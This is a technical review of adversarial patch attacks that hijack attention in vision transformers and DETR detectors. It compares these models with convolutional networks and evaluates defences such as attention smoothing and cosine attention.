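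A second stack, the decoder, starts from a fixed set of learned vectors, typically 100, called object queries. The decoder uses attention to update each query with information from the encoder's output, and the model then turns each one into a box and a class. Most pictures contain far fewer than 100 objects, so one of the classes is "no object".

This design lets a patch in one corner hide an object in another. If the object's tokens attend mainly to the patch, they take in the patch's value instead of useful context. The object queries can also attend directly to the patch instead of the object's tokens. In both cases, the model predicts "no object" even though the ResNet may have processed the object correctly.

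The attack targets one token, but it isn't strictly a one-token attack because the patch changes others too. Each cell of the grid draws on a region much larger than 32×32 pixels, and the patch affects every cell whose region overlaps it.

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked four versions of DETR. R50 and R101 use ResNets with 50 and 101 layers. The DC5 versions double the grid's resolution in both directions, which gives 2,500 tokens for the same image instead of 625. By the formula for the simplified layer, a key then needs a lead of 12.4, rather than 11.0, to get 99% of a query's attention.

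### Mean average precision

A detector can miss an object, invent one, or draw the box in the wrong place, so simple accuracy is a poor score. The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which counts a predicted box as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted 100×100-pixel box lies 20 pixels to the side of a true box of the same size, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, so the IoU is 0.67.

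Each prediction has a confidence score. Accepting less confident predictions finds more of the true objects (higher recall), but usually lowers the share of predictions that are correct (precision). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. The standard version for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The shifted box in the example meets four of these thresholds. Papers give mAP on a scale from 0 to 100, and a lower value under attack means a stronger attack.

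### The attack

Lovisotto and colleagues took 100 COCO images and placed a square patch near the top left corner of each. Even the largest patch, 64×64 pixels, covered less than 0.64% of the image. They ran 1,000 steps of PGD to make the detector output "no object" everywhere. The score excludes boxes that lie more than half inside the patch, so the attacker gains nothing by covering an object.

The attention term rewards attention to a single key, the token at the centre of the patch, and only in the first encoder layer. It uses the hard maximum over heads, which had weakened the attack on ViT and DeiT. Lovisotto and colleagues chose the first layer because they suspected that large activations from the ResNet make the transformer vulnerable at its input. Like the original transformer, DETR normalizes tokens after attention rather than before it, so the ResNet's output reaches the first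 attention layer without being rescaled. An attacker may therefore be able to make a key much longer there than in ViT or DeiT.

The resulting mAP for each patch size and objective was:

| Patch and objective | R50 | DC5-R50 | R101 | DC5-R101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| 64×64, standard loss | 34.91 | 17.67 | 31.76 | 34.71 |
| 64×64, standard loss + attention | 21.03 | 7.34 | 2.07 | 4.19 |
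| 64×64, attention only | 29.52 | 15.03 | 2.05 | 10.18 |
| 56×56, standard loss | 37.74 | 24.13 | 32.06 | 38.28 |
| 56×56, standard loss + attention | 28.19 | 14.68 | 3.30 | 6.82 |
| 56×56, attention only | 38.14 | 20.18 | 5.60 | 14.27 |
| 48×48, standard loss | 42.08 | 27.69 | 37.89 | 41.32 |
| 48×48, standard loss + attention | 34.88 | 18.94 | 9.80 | 17.05 |
| 48×48, attention only | 42.19 | 32.60 | 12.85 | 17.55 |

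Adding the attention term strengthens the attack in all twelve comparisons, by 7 to 14 points with ResNet-50 and by 24 to 31 points with ResNet-101. On the image classifiers, it added at most 11 points to a well-optimized attack. Using the attention term alone, with no loss on the detector's output, beats the standard loss in nine of the twelve comparisons. On R101 with the largest patch, it lowers mAP to 2.05, about the same as with both losses.

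The attacker's goal may explain part of the difference between DETR and classifiers. The attacker wants DETR to miss an object, and DETR can output "no object" when it finds no evidence of one. A classifier must always output a class, so removing the evidence for the correct class works only if another class then scores higher.

Some of the gain may also come from a weak baseline. Lovisotto and colleagues don't say whether the attacks on DETR used momentum, which helped more than the attention term did on several classifiers. The gain is uneven too. Rewarding attention alone is no better than the standard loss on R50 with the two smaller patches, and it is worse on DC5-R50 with the smallest. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, describe the attack as inconsistent on DETR with a ResNet-50. Nobody has explained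 why the deeper ResNet makes the detector so much easier to attack.

### Restoring one token

For the replacement test, Lovisotto and colleagues ran the ResNet on both the clean and the patched image. They copied the features of the targeted cell from the clean grid into the patched grid, then ran the transformer on the result. All other cells kept whatever changes the patch had caused. For 64×64 patches, the mAP after this repair was:

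| Patch optimized with | R50 | DC5-R50 | R101 | DC5-R101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 38.96 | 17.51 | 33.35 | 35.67 |
| Standard loss + attention | 51.85 | 52.92 | 48.85 | 56.61 |
| Attention only | 52.13 | 53.48 | 50.71 | 57.11 |

On DC5-R50, restoring one token out of at least 2,500 raises mAP from 7.34 to 52.92, close to the clean 54.25. If the attacker used only the standard loss, the same repair changes nothing, with mAP at 17.67 before and 17.51 after. Across all models and patch sizes, the repair reverses at least 89% of the damage when the attacker combined the two losses, and at most 23% when the attacker used the standard loss. (A few repaired scores are slightly above the clean ones, so differences of half a point mean little with 100 images.)

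When the attacker optimizes for attention to one token, nearly all of the harm depends on that token. The other changed tokens do little damage without it, even though a 64×64 patch covers 16 cells of the DC5 grid and influences additional cells.

The result for the standard loss is harder to interpret. It shows that the harm doesn't depend on this token, but the attacker had no reason to favour it over its neighbours. A standard patch could have captured attention through a neighbouring token, or through several at once, so that restoring one left the others still capturing attention. A fairer comparison would restore whichever token under the patch receives the most attention, and then restore the others one by one.

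The test shows that the targeted token is necessary for the harm, but not that it is sufficient. One could test sufficiency by copying the attacked cell into an otherwise clean grid and checking whether mAP falls just as far.

### Attention or value?

Restoring the whole token removes both the key that attracts attention and the value that the token passes on. The test therefore can't show whether the detector fails because attention has left the objects or because other tokens receive a harmful value. If the attacker increases the token's norm to get a larger key, the value probably grows too, and every token that attends to it receives an unusually large vector.

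Restoring the token also removes it from the later encoder layers and from the decoder's input. The damage could therefore occur mainly in the decoder, with the object queries drawn to the patch. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, argue that earlier work overlooked this route, and they add a decoder term to their attack. They doubt that one patch can easily attract tokens from all over the image, because objects and background have very different features. In their example from a detector, a patch trained to attract attention changed it mostly nearby, so they reward attention only from tokens within the same object's box. Lovisotto and colleagues show examples in which a corner patch draws attention from across the image. They optimized a separate patch for each image, which may explain the difference.

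Two further repairs of the patched image, which Lovisotto and colleagues did not run, would separate the effect of attention from that of the value. Both would be made in the first encoder layer. The first would restore the clean attention weights but keep the attacked token's value, and the second would keep the captured attention but restore the clean value. If only the first repair brought the objects back, lost attention would be the cause, regardless of the attacked token's value. If only the second did, the value would be the cause, and it would do harm even at the token's ordinary attention weight. If each repair worked on its own, the attack would need both the captured attention and the attacked value. Because the attacked token persists in later layers through the residual connections, the experimenter would have to repeat the repairs there and in the decoder.

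### Detectors that look at only a few positions

An attack on a different kind of attention comes closer to separating the two roles. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, wanted to avoid comparing every position with every other, which becomes very expensive on fine grids. In their deformable attention, each query reads the features at only a few points. For one head, the output for query i is

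o_i = Σ_k A_ik · v(p_i + Δ_ik),

where p_i is the query's own position, Δ_ik the offset to its k-th sampling point, and v(·) the value at that point. The model computes both the offsets and the weights A_ik from the query token alone, by multiplying it by a learned matrix. The weights still pass through a softmax, but the model compares no queries with keys.

The attacker therefore has no key to move towards the queries. A query takes no information from the patch, regardless of its appearance, unless one of the query's few sampling points lands there. To make distant queries sample the patch, the attacker has to change the tokens from which the model computes their sampling offsets.

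Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) developed patch attacks on Deformable DETR in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*. They optimized patches on 360 COCO images and tested them on 40 others. A combination of Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool failed to lower the detector's average precision substantially, even with larger patches. Their most elaborate attack uses two patches. The attacker optimizes a source patch to steer the sampling points towards a target patch, and optimizes the target patch only to increase the detector's loss. Together, the two patches reduced average precision to 0% while covering less than 0.4% of the image.

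A simpler version uses only the source patch, which steers the sampling points towards ordinary image content. It also damaged detection, but needed larger patches. This suggests that misdirected attention does some harm by itself, and much more when it leads to harmful content. The evidence is not conclusive, because the source patch is a square of unrestricted pixels and could disturb the detector in other ways.

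### Corrupting attention without a patch

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, August 2026) removes the attracting token altogether. The attacker may change every pixel, but by at most 8/255, so the image looks the same to a person. The attack takes the tokens inside the boxes that DETR detects in the clean image and pushes their attention logits towards a chosen pattern. It does not use the detector's output while optimizing the pixels.

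They tried four patterns on DETR with a ResNet-50, using all 5,000 COCO validation images:

| Target for the attention logits | mAP |
|---|---|
| No attack | 42.1 |
| Random noise of the same strength | 39.9 |
| All logits equal | 0.97 |
| Order of the logits reversed | 1.28 |
| Highest logit moved to the least-attended key, the rest flattened | 2.48 |
| Logits shuffled | 2.58 |

With equal logits, each object token would receive the plain average of all values, so the damage would not require a dominant token or a special value. Because all four patterns succeed, Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself.

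The experiment also allows a cleaner test of whether to reward attention before or after the softmax. When the attacker targeted the logits, mAP was 0.97 for equal attention and 1.28 for reversed attention. When the attacker targeted the same patterns in the attention weights, mAP was 7.96 and 7.45. The attack uses only one loss, so a poor balance between two losses can't explain the difference, as it could in the comparison of Attention-Fool with Patch-Fool. This supports Lovisotto and colleagues' argument for logits, at least for small changes to a whole image.

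The advantage over an ordinary attack is modest in absolute terms. Yahn and colleagues attacked the detector's boxes and classes with the same pixel limit and the same ten steps, and reduced mAP from 42.1 to 4.1, so an attack with no attention objective achieves 92% of the drop. (The attention in their title refers to a learned map of where to change the image, not to the model's own attention.) Jayasundara and colleagues also list 21.0 for Attention-Fool, but that number matches the R50 result from the 100-image experiment. In that experiment a visible patch lowered mAP from 53.00, so the two attacks can't be compared like for like.

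The collapse also doesn't prove that attention causes the failure, because changing the pixels alters the object tokens and their values along with the attention logits. The attack works best when it targets the last encoder layer. To change the logits there, it has to change the tokens that come out of the ResNet and the five earlier encoder layers, which may already have corrupted the information about the objects. Random noise is a weak control for this because it doesn't push the features in a consistent direction.

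A transfer test makes this concern more serious. Jayasundara and colleagues optimized their changes against DETR's dot-product attention, then ran the images through DINO, a detector with deformable attention and the same type of ResNet. DINO's mAP fell from 49.2 to 12.19, although its encoder has no query-key logits to corrupt. The two encoders may use similar features to determine where to attend, but it is at least as likely that the attack damages the features the ResNet extracts, before any attention is computed.

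## DeiT and ResNet under the same one-token attack: why convolution has no direct equivalent

If attention makes a transformer vulnerable to a single adversarial square, a network without attention should withstand the same attack better. Gu and colleagues tested this with an ordinary cross-entropy attack, which doesn't optimize for attention. One square fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. The convolutional network was less vulnerable but not immune, and attention may explain only part of the difference.

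### Two pairs of models trained alike

Such a gap means little if the two models were also trained differently. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of the ways transformers fail, notes that early claims that transformers are robust often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained ones with smaller convolutional networks. Training can matter as much as architecture. Of the four transformers that Cools and colleagues attacked, the most vulnerable was trained without labels.

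Gu and colleagues also show that a convolutional network's fooling rate depends on how it is normalized. They tested ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes. The standard version had a fooling rate of 35.9%. Weight standardization, which rescales the learned filters, raised it to 51.3%, and group normalization, which rescales the features, raised it to 52.6%. Using both raised it to 71.1%. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.0% and 93.8%. The 35-point spread within this one architecture is larger than the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet50.

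The main comparison uses ResNet50 and ResNet18 models trained with the recipe for DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny. Clean accuracy is similar within each pair, at 79.85% for DeiT-small against 78.79% for ResNet50, and 72.18% for DeiT-tiny against 69.39% for ResNet18. The match isn't perfect, because DeiT and ResNet use different kinds of normalization, and the CIFAR10 test shows that this difference can matter a great deal.

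The researchers also damaged randomly chosen squares with 15 types of ordinary corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at the highest severity. Fooling rates in percent were:

| Squares changed | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 1.8 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 96 corrupted | 7.4 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 31.6 |
| 160 corrupted | 22.1 | 43.4 | 35.8 | 56.4 |
| All 196 corrupted | 38.9 | 49.8 | 55.9 | 61.3 |
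| 1 adversarial | 61.5 | 30.6 | 63.3 | 39.4 |
| 2 adversarial | 95.4 | 59.3 | 95.8 | 73.8 |
| 4 adversarial | 100 | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 |

An attacker has to perturb two square patches of an image to do about as much damage to ResNet50 as one patch does to DeiT-small. But under ordinary corruption, the transformers do better than ResNet50 at every level of corruption.

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which can ignore a square full of noise but which optimized pixels can easily misdirect. The corruption figures partly support this. DeiT-small's lead is largest, at 21 points, when 160 squares are corrupted and 36 are clean. The lead falls to 11 points when every square is corrupted. Attention then has no clean squares to pick out, so something else must account for at least part of the remaining lead.

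The transformers were also more vulnerable to adversarial squares in other tests. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong class, chosen at random for each image, it succeeded on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet50. Successful attacks also took fewer steps on the transformers, averaging 294 for DeiT-small and 455 for ResNet50.

Part of the gap depends on the square lining up with the transformer's grid. DeiT-small's rate falls to 47.9% when the square is placed at random positions. If ResNet50's rate stays near 30.6% at those positions, misalignment removes about 14 of the 31 points between them. The gap may also be smaller in larger models, since Fu and colleagues found DeiT-B and ResNet-152 practically tied when the attacker used only cross-entropy.

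### Where the gradient goes

To find out whether the squares attract attention, Gu and colleagues needed a measure that works for both architectures. They used gradient maps, which show how strongly a class score would respond to a small change in each pixel. For each attacked image, they recorded whether the largest gradient lay inside the square and what share of the total gradient the square received:

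| Gradient of the true class | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient lies in the square | 8.3% | 0.17% | 3.67% | 0.01% |
| Square's share of the total gradient | 1.98% | 0.42% | 1.04% | 0.24% |

The attacked square covers 0.51% of the image. If its pixels were no different from the rest, it would have 0.51% of the gradient and contain the largest gradient 0.51% of the time. On DeiT-small, it has about four times that share and contains the largest gradient about 16 times as often. On each ResNet, both figures are below 0.51%. The results are similar for the gradient of the wrong class, where the square on DeiT-small has 2.21% of the gradient and contains the largest gradient 9.63% of the time.

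These figures support a difference between the architectures, but not a complete takeover of attention. Over 98% of DeiT-small's gradient lies outside the square, and Gu and colleagues say that the model's main attention remains on the object. Yet they derive their defence by assuming that the attacked token's attention weight is close to 1 and all others are close to 0. If that were true of the class token throughout the network, changes elsewhere in the image would hardly matter, and the square should have far more than 2% of the gradient.

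The gradient is an imperfect guide to influence. It measures the response to a small further change, and the attacker has already pushed the square's pixels towards a maximum of the loss. Near a maximum, small changes have little effect, so a square can determine the answer and still have a small gradient. The ResNet figures could therefore understate the square's influence. A large gradient also doesn't show how the attacked token affects the answer, because the gradient may come from the token's value as well as from its key.

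Attention rollout comes closer to the mechanism. It averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer, accounts for the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers to estimate how much of each square reaches the final tokens. Gu and colleagues show examples in which rollout assigns more attention to the adversarial squares, but they don't report averages over many images. Rollout also ignores the values and the feed-forward networks, so it can't show whether the information from the square does any harm. ResNet has no attention weights, so the paper shows its averaged feature maps instead, which measure something different.

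An attacker can also manipulate such maps. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) adds a term to the patch's objective that lowers the values of an explanatory heat map inside the patch, so the patch can change the prediction without standing out on the map. Gu and colleagues' attack has no such term, but in general a square can be harmful even if the map shows nothing unusual there.

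### Fixed weights and computed weights

The reason to expect a difference lies in how the two operations combine information. A convolution computes its output at position i as

y_i = Σ_δ W_δ x_{i+δ},

where δ runs over the offsets in a small window, often 3×3, and W_δ is the learned matrix for that offset. Training sets these matrices, and they stay the same for every image. If an attacker changes the input at position p from x_p to x_p′, the output changes by

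y_i′ − y_i = W_{p−i} (x_p′ − x_p)

when p lies in the window around i, and by nothing otherwise. Every other term in the sum stays the same. The attacker can add a harmful contribution, but within this one operation can't reduce what the object contributes.

An attention head computes its mixing weights from the image. In the first layer, the other tokens are still unchanged, so for any query i other than the attacked token's own, a new key at p changes the weight of every other token j to

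A_ij′ = A_ij · (1 − A_ip′) / (1 − A_ip).

If the attacked token's weight rises from 0.5% to 90%, the contribution of every other token falls to about a tenth of what it was. The attacker therefore adds a value to the head's output and removes most of the object's information from it. One key can do this to many queries at once, wherever they are in the image.

A convolutional network also needs many layers to carry information to distant parts of an image. In theory, the region that can influence an output grows in proportion to the number of layers, N. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) draws on an analysis showing that the region with a noticeable influence grows only in proportion to √N, and that the influence falls off from the region's centre like a bell curve. A small square of perturbed pixels can therefore strongly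 affect nearby features while barely affecting distant ones.

### What a convolutional network has instead

This argument covers only a single convolution, and a whole network contains other operations. Convolutional networks were vulnerable to adversarial patches before vision transformers existed. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presents small printed patches that make classifiers output a chosen class regardless of the other items in the scene. So a patch must be able to outweigh an object without attention, and several parts of a convolutional network behave a little like attention.

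ReLU, the most common of these, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the object contributes 3 to some feature and the attacked square contributes −5. The sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, removing the object's contribution. The input has in effect switched off a connection. But the attacker has to do this separately for each feature, and can do so only where the square's influence overlaps with the object's. Capturing a query in an attention head, by contrast, weakens all features of the other tokens' values together.

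Max-pooling passes on only the largest number in a window, so a 10 from the square replaces a 3 from the object. ResNet uses it once, near the input and in small windows, so the replacement happens only next to the square. At the end, ResNet averages its features over all positions. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) finds, in theory and in experiments, that average pooling dampens perturbations more than max-pooling does. In a small network with random weights, the change left after averaging also shrank as the feature map grew.

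Some convolutional networks have channel attention, which depends on the whole image. It averages each feature over all positions, passes the averages through a small network, and multiplies each feature by a factor between 0 and 1. A square that shifts the averages could weaken a distant object's features. But it couldn't give its own position more weight than others, because each feature's factor is the same at every position. Gu and colleagues' ResNets don't have channel attention, so the comparison with DeiT doesn't show how much channel attention would help an attacker.

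Group normalization may have a similar effect. Standard ResNets use batch normalization, which applies fixed statistics from training when the network classifies a new image. Group normalization computes the mean and spread from the image itself, across all positions. A square with very large features increases the spread, so the network scales down every other feature in the same group. That could help explain why group normalization raised ResNet18's fooling rate on CIFAR10 by almost 17 points. It can't fully explain the CIFAR10 results, because weight standardization, which leaves the filters fixed at test time, had nearly the same effect.

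The nearest equivalent to attention hijacking is probably a square whose features are so large that they dominate the final average. Yu and colleagues found this in ResNet-50 with universal patches that covered 5% of the image. They compared the largest change the patch caused at any position with the average length of the clean feature vectors. The ratio rises with depth:

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Change at the patch, relative to the average clean feature |
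|---|---|
| Second | 1.05 |
| Third | 1.80 |
| Fourth | 2.98 |
| Fifth (final feature map) | 3.39 |

They also explain why the features have to be large. By their estimate, a patch that works on any image must change the final features by a total length of at least 71% of the clean features' total. The changes cluster around the patch, so the largest change has to be at least 2.2 times the average clean feature. This held for 99.2% of the test images. *PatchGuard*, a 2020 defence unrelated to the anomaly-detection paper of the same name, exploits the same effect by using a network whose features each depend on a small area. An attacker can then corrupt only a few features and has to make them abnormally large.

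Producing large features is still a less efficient attack than capturing attention weight. For a 224×224 image, ResNet-50 averages 7 × 7 = 49 positions, each with a fixed weight of 1/49. For one position to supply half of the total length, its vector has to be 48 times as long as each of the others. In attention, a key gets half of a query's weight when its logit is 5.28 higher than the others, and each further unit multiplies the ratio of its weight to their combined weight by e. Average pooling also keeps the object's features in the sum at full strength, so the attacker has to outweigh them, whereas a captured attention head largely drops them.

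To counter such patches, Yu and colleagues cap the length of each feature vector at a multiple of the average length, and they report much better robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) continues this work. The 2021 patches had about ten times the area of a one-token patch and had to work on many images. A square tuned to one image may need a smaller change, so the measurements don't show that one-token attacks on ResNet rely on the same effect.

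### Attention or global mixing?

Unlike ResNet, DeiT computes its mixing weights from the image and mixes information across the whole image in every layer. MLP-Mixer helps to separate these two differences. It cuts the image into squares as a vision transformer does, and each square can influence every other in a single layer, but its learned mixing weights are the same for every image. The nonlinearity between the mixing steps can still gate information, much as ReLU does.

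Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, attacked all three kinds of model on 300 ImageNet images. They picked the square with the strongest loss gradient and optimized its pixels for up to 100 steps. Robust accuracies in percent were:

| Model | No attack | One square | Two squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 88.70 | 13.62 | 0.9 |
| DeiT | 85.71 | 17.27 | 0.9 |
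| DeiT, distilled | 87.70 | 17.94 | 0.0 |
| MLP-Mixer | 83.72 | 26.91 | 5.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.38 | 19.90 | 4.65 |
| Wide ResNet | 87.04 | 26.57 | 9.96 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.71 | 49.50 | 32.22 |

MLP-Mixer withstands a one-square attack better than any transformer in the table. It beats the standard DeiT by 9.6 points, or about 29 images, which is unlikely to be chance. It also does at least as well as ResNet-50. Global mixing alone therefore doesn't seem to make a model as vulnerable as a transformer.

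The comparison between transformers and ResNets is much less clear. DeiT and ResNet-50 differ by only eight images, which could easily be chance. Joshi and colleagues say that ResNets outperform transformers by up to about 30%, but this depends entirely on ResNet-101. ResNet-101 is almost 30 points more robust than ResNet-50, a larger difference than between ResNet-50 and any transformer in the table. It was also the only model they attacked with a larger step size, which they chose after a search for the best settings. They used published models that had been trained differently, so architecture is only one possible explanation.

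Their random choice of square may also have narrowed the gap between the ResNets and the transformers. In Fu and colleagues' tests, choosing by gradient instead made the attack stronger on ResNet-50 but weaker on DeiT-S. If the same is true here, the random choice would have made the ResNets look more robust and the transformers less robust.

Gu and colleagues trained the models for their comparison themselves, and they also found that the Mixer resembles a ResNet. Its base version had a fooling rate of 31.36%. They also tested Swin, a transformer that computes attention only among tokens in the same local window and shifts the windows between layers. Swin was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Arranged by the two properties, the fooling rates are:

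| | Mixing weights fixed after training | Mixing weights computed from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly local mixing | ResNet50: 30.6% | Swin: similar to convolutional networks |
| Mixing across the whole image | Mixer-base: 31.36% | DeiT-small: 61.5% |

Only the model that combines attention with global reach is much more vulnerable. This suggests that the vulnerability depends on both computing weights from the image and applying them across all of it. LeViT, a hybrid of convolutions and attention, falls between the convolutional networks and the transformers, which fits this pattern.

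Each cell of the table is based on only one design, though, and the designs differ in other ways. Swin starts with tokens of 4×4 pixels, so a 16×16 patch covers sixteen of them, and it averages its final tokens instead of reading a class token. Mixer-base is larger than DeiT-small. Gu and colleagues conclude from the Mixer result that self-attention causes the vulnerability. That is the most plausible explanation, but a cleaner test would retrain a single transformer with its attention weights fixed or their reach restricted, then repeat the attack.

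### Corner and centre

The position of the square matters far more for ResNet than for the transformers. Lovisotto and colleagues first attacked the top left corner and then moved the patch to the centre. Robust accuracies in percent under cross-entropy with momentum were:

| Model | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 49.0 | 31.1 |
| ViT-B | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B-384 | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| DeiT-B | 16.8 | 20.9 |
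| DeiT-B-384 | 41.7 | 42.3 |

Moving the patch lowers ResNet50's accuracy by 18 points, while the transformers' accuracy changes by about four points at most and not always in the same direction.

One possible explanation is that ImageNet photographs usually show the object in the middle, where a patch covers part of it. To check this, Gu and colleagues attacked each of the 196 squares in turn and repeated the test on images selected for the position of the object. Averaging the four corner squares and the four central squares in their maps gives these fooling rates:

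| Model and images | Corner squares | Central squares |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 15% | 42% |
| DeiT-small | 66% | 73% |
| ResNet18 | 19% | 56% |
| ResNet18, objects in the corners | 40% | 56% |
| DeiT-tiny | 71% | 66% |
| DeiT-tiny, objects in the centre | 74% | 78% |

Central squares remain the better target on ResNet18 even when the objects are in the corners, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the architecture causes the pattern, not the data. But both seem to contribute, because the difference between central and corner squares shrinks from 37 points to 16 when the objects are in the corners. The object's position may account for more than half of the effect, unless the selected images differ in some other way.

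The architectural part fits the way a convolution spreads information. A pixel in the centre falls within more windows than one in a corner, and this difference grows over the layers. If a square's influence spreads like a bell curve, much of the curve around a corner square falls outside the image. In a transformer, every token can attend directly to every other token, regardless of position. Some variation remains because the position vectors still distinguish the squares, and individual squares on DeiT-small range from 42% to 78%. If global reach alone evens out the effect of position, MLP-Mixer should show a similarly flat map, but neither Gu and colleagues nor Joshi and colleagues publish a map for it.

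Moving a finished patch also affects the two architectures differently. Patches made for DeiT-small still worked about 8% of the time after a shift of exactly one square across or down. On both ResNets, the rate stayed below 0.7% for every shift tested, including shifts of 16 and 32 pixels. Gu and colleagues interpret the transfer between squares as a sign that an aligned patch can still attract attention in its new place. But a value that is harmful wherever it enters the image would produce the same result.

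Position affects only one side of the comparison, so it also changes the size of the gap. In Gu and colleagues' maps, DeiT-small's fooling rate is 51 points above ResNet50's in the corners and 30 points above it in the centre. In Lovisotto and colleagues' test with momentum, DeiT-B scores 32 points below ResNet50 in the corner and 10 points below it in the centre. Without momentum, DeiT-B scores higher than ResNet50 in the centre, at 44.2% compared with 41.5%. A comparison that attacks only the corner therefore overstates convolution's robustness against an attacker who can choose which square to attack.

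## Changing the attention layer so that one token cannot dominate

Changing how attention works inside one model and repeating the attack tests the role of attention more directly than comparing DeiT with ResNet, because those two networks differ in many other ways. If captured attention causes the errors, limiting how much of it one token can receive should prevent many of them. The published defences partly support this, but their results come from attacks that may not have been adapted to the defence, or from attacks of a different kind. Some vision transformers also classify ordinary images correctly while concentrating attention on a few background patches, so concentration alone can't explain the errors.

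### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Gu and colleagues propose Smoothed Attention, which divides every attention logit by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

A_ij = exp(B_ij / T) / Σ_m exp(B_im / T).

Dividing by T shrinks the gaps between logits, so a key needs a larger lead to get the same share of attention. For one key with 196 equal rivals, the attention weights are:

| Lead over the rivals | T = 1 | T = 1.3 | T = 2 |
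|---|---|---|---|
| 5.28 | 50% | 23% | 7% |
| 7.50 | 90% | 62% | 18% |
| 9.87 | 99% | 91% | 42% |
| 15.00 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 90% |

At T = 2, a lead that used to give one token 99% of a query's attention gives it only 42%. But Gu and colleagues tested temperatures only up to 1.3, where the same lead still gives the token 91%. To get back to 99% at 1.3, the attacker has to raise the lead from 9.87 to 12.83. The rough formula for the simplified attention layer then gives a required change of 1.60 per entry instead of 1.23. Smoothing this mild mainly weakens attacks that draw only part of a query's attention.

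Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny more robust and rarely reduced their clean accuracy. They plotted these results without giving the values, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely. Smoothing also helped LeViT, a hybrid of convolutions and attention, but made almost no difference to Swin. This fits their explanation, because Swin's local windows already limit how much attention a single square can draw, so smoothing has less to correct.

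In principle, smoothing attention weights is a good way to test whether raised attention matters to an attack. Smoothing pulls the weights towards their average, so it lowers unusually high weights the most and leaves average weights roughly unchanged. It should therefore hardly help if a patch does its damage through a harmful value vector passed on at an ordinary weight.

The mathematical argument for the defence is weaker. Gu and colleagues state that smoothing reduces the difference between a layer's output under attack and its output on the clean image. This can't hold in general, because without an attack the original layer's difference is zero, while the smoothed layer usually produces a different output. Smoothing brings the output closer to normal only when the attack has distorted attention more than the temperature does.

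### Did the attacker adapt?

Gu and colleagues don't say whether they optimized new patches for the smoothed models. This matters because one-token patches often fail on models they weren't made for. In their transfer tests, patches made for one DeiT model fooled the other at most 1.8% of the time. If the temperature is added after training, a smoothed model keeps the original weights, so patches should transfer to it much better, but some would probably fail just because the layer's output has changed. Testing with old patches would therefore make almost any change to the model look like a defence.

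An attacker with white-box access can include the temperature when computing gradients, and smoothing might make the search easier. Jain and Dutta slightly strengthened their whole-image attack by scaling down the attention logits, which exposed some of the gradient that the softmax had been masking. A convincing test would optimize new patches at each temperature, using momentum and an objective that steers queries towards the attacked key, such as the one Lovisotto and colleagues used. It would also measure the attention weight that the patch receives.

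Training with a temperature doesn't guarantee protection either. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as dividing the queries by T, so the model can cancel the temperature by learning queries T times as long. Its attention weights would then be the same as without the temperature, and it would be just as vulnerable to attack.

### Setting a maximum lead

A stricter approach is to give every query and key a length of 1 and multiply their dot product by a fixed number s:

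B_ij = s · cos(q_i, k_j).

This is cosine attention. Its logits always lie between −s and s, so no key can lead another by more than 2s, however the attacker chooses the pixels. With 196 rivals, the highest attention weight one key can reach is

e^(2s) / (e^(2s) + 196).

The limit is 3.6% for s = 1, 22% for s = 2, and 99% for s = 4.94. It therefore protects the model only if s is small and training can't raise s later.

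A low limit can still let the model focus on an object that covers many squares, while restricting a single attacked square. Suppose an object covers 20 squares and s = 2. If all 20 squares have the highest possible logit and the other 177 tokens have the lowest, the object gets 86% of the attention. If only one attacked square has the highest logit and all other tokens have the lowest, it gets 22%. If the attacked square and the object's 20 squares all have the highest logit, the attacked square gets only 4%.

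However, the arithmetic covers only one head in one layer. The patch can influence the tokens again in every later layer, and the attacker may also lower the logits of the object's keys once information from the patch has reached them. The cap also does not limit the values. At a weight of 22%, a value ten times as long as the others would still contribute more than all of them combined. Normalization before attention limits the length of the token, but the value matrix can stretch some directions more than others. A one-token attack on a model trained with a fixed, small s would show how much of the vulnerability remains when no key can dominate a query's attention.

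### Training the model to spread its attention

*PatchGuard*, the 2025 paper on image anomaly detection, also tries to prevent concentrated attention, but through training. It defines a layer's attention degree as the average number of tokens each token attends to. Brain scans with widely spread attention were less vulnerable in both a normally trained ViT-Base and one trained on attacked images. This is only a correlation, and those scans may be easier for other reasons.

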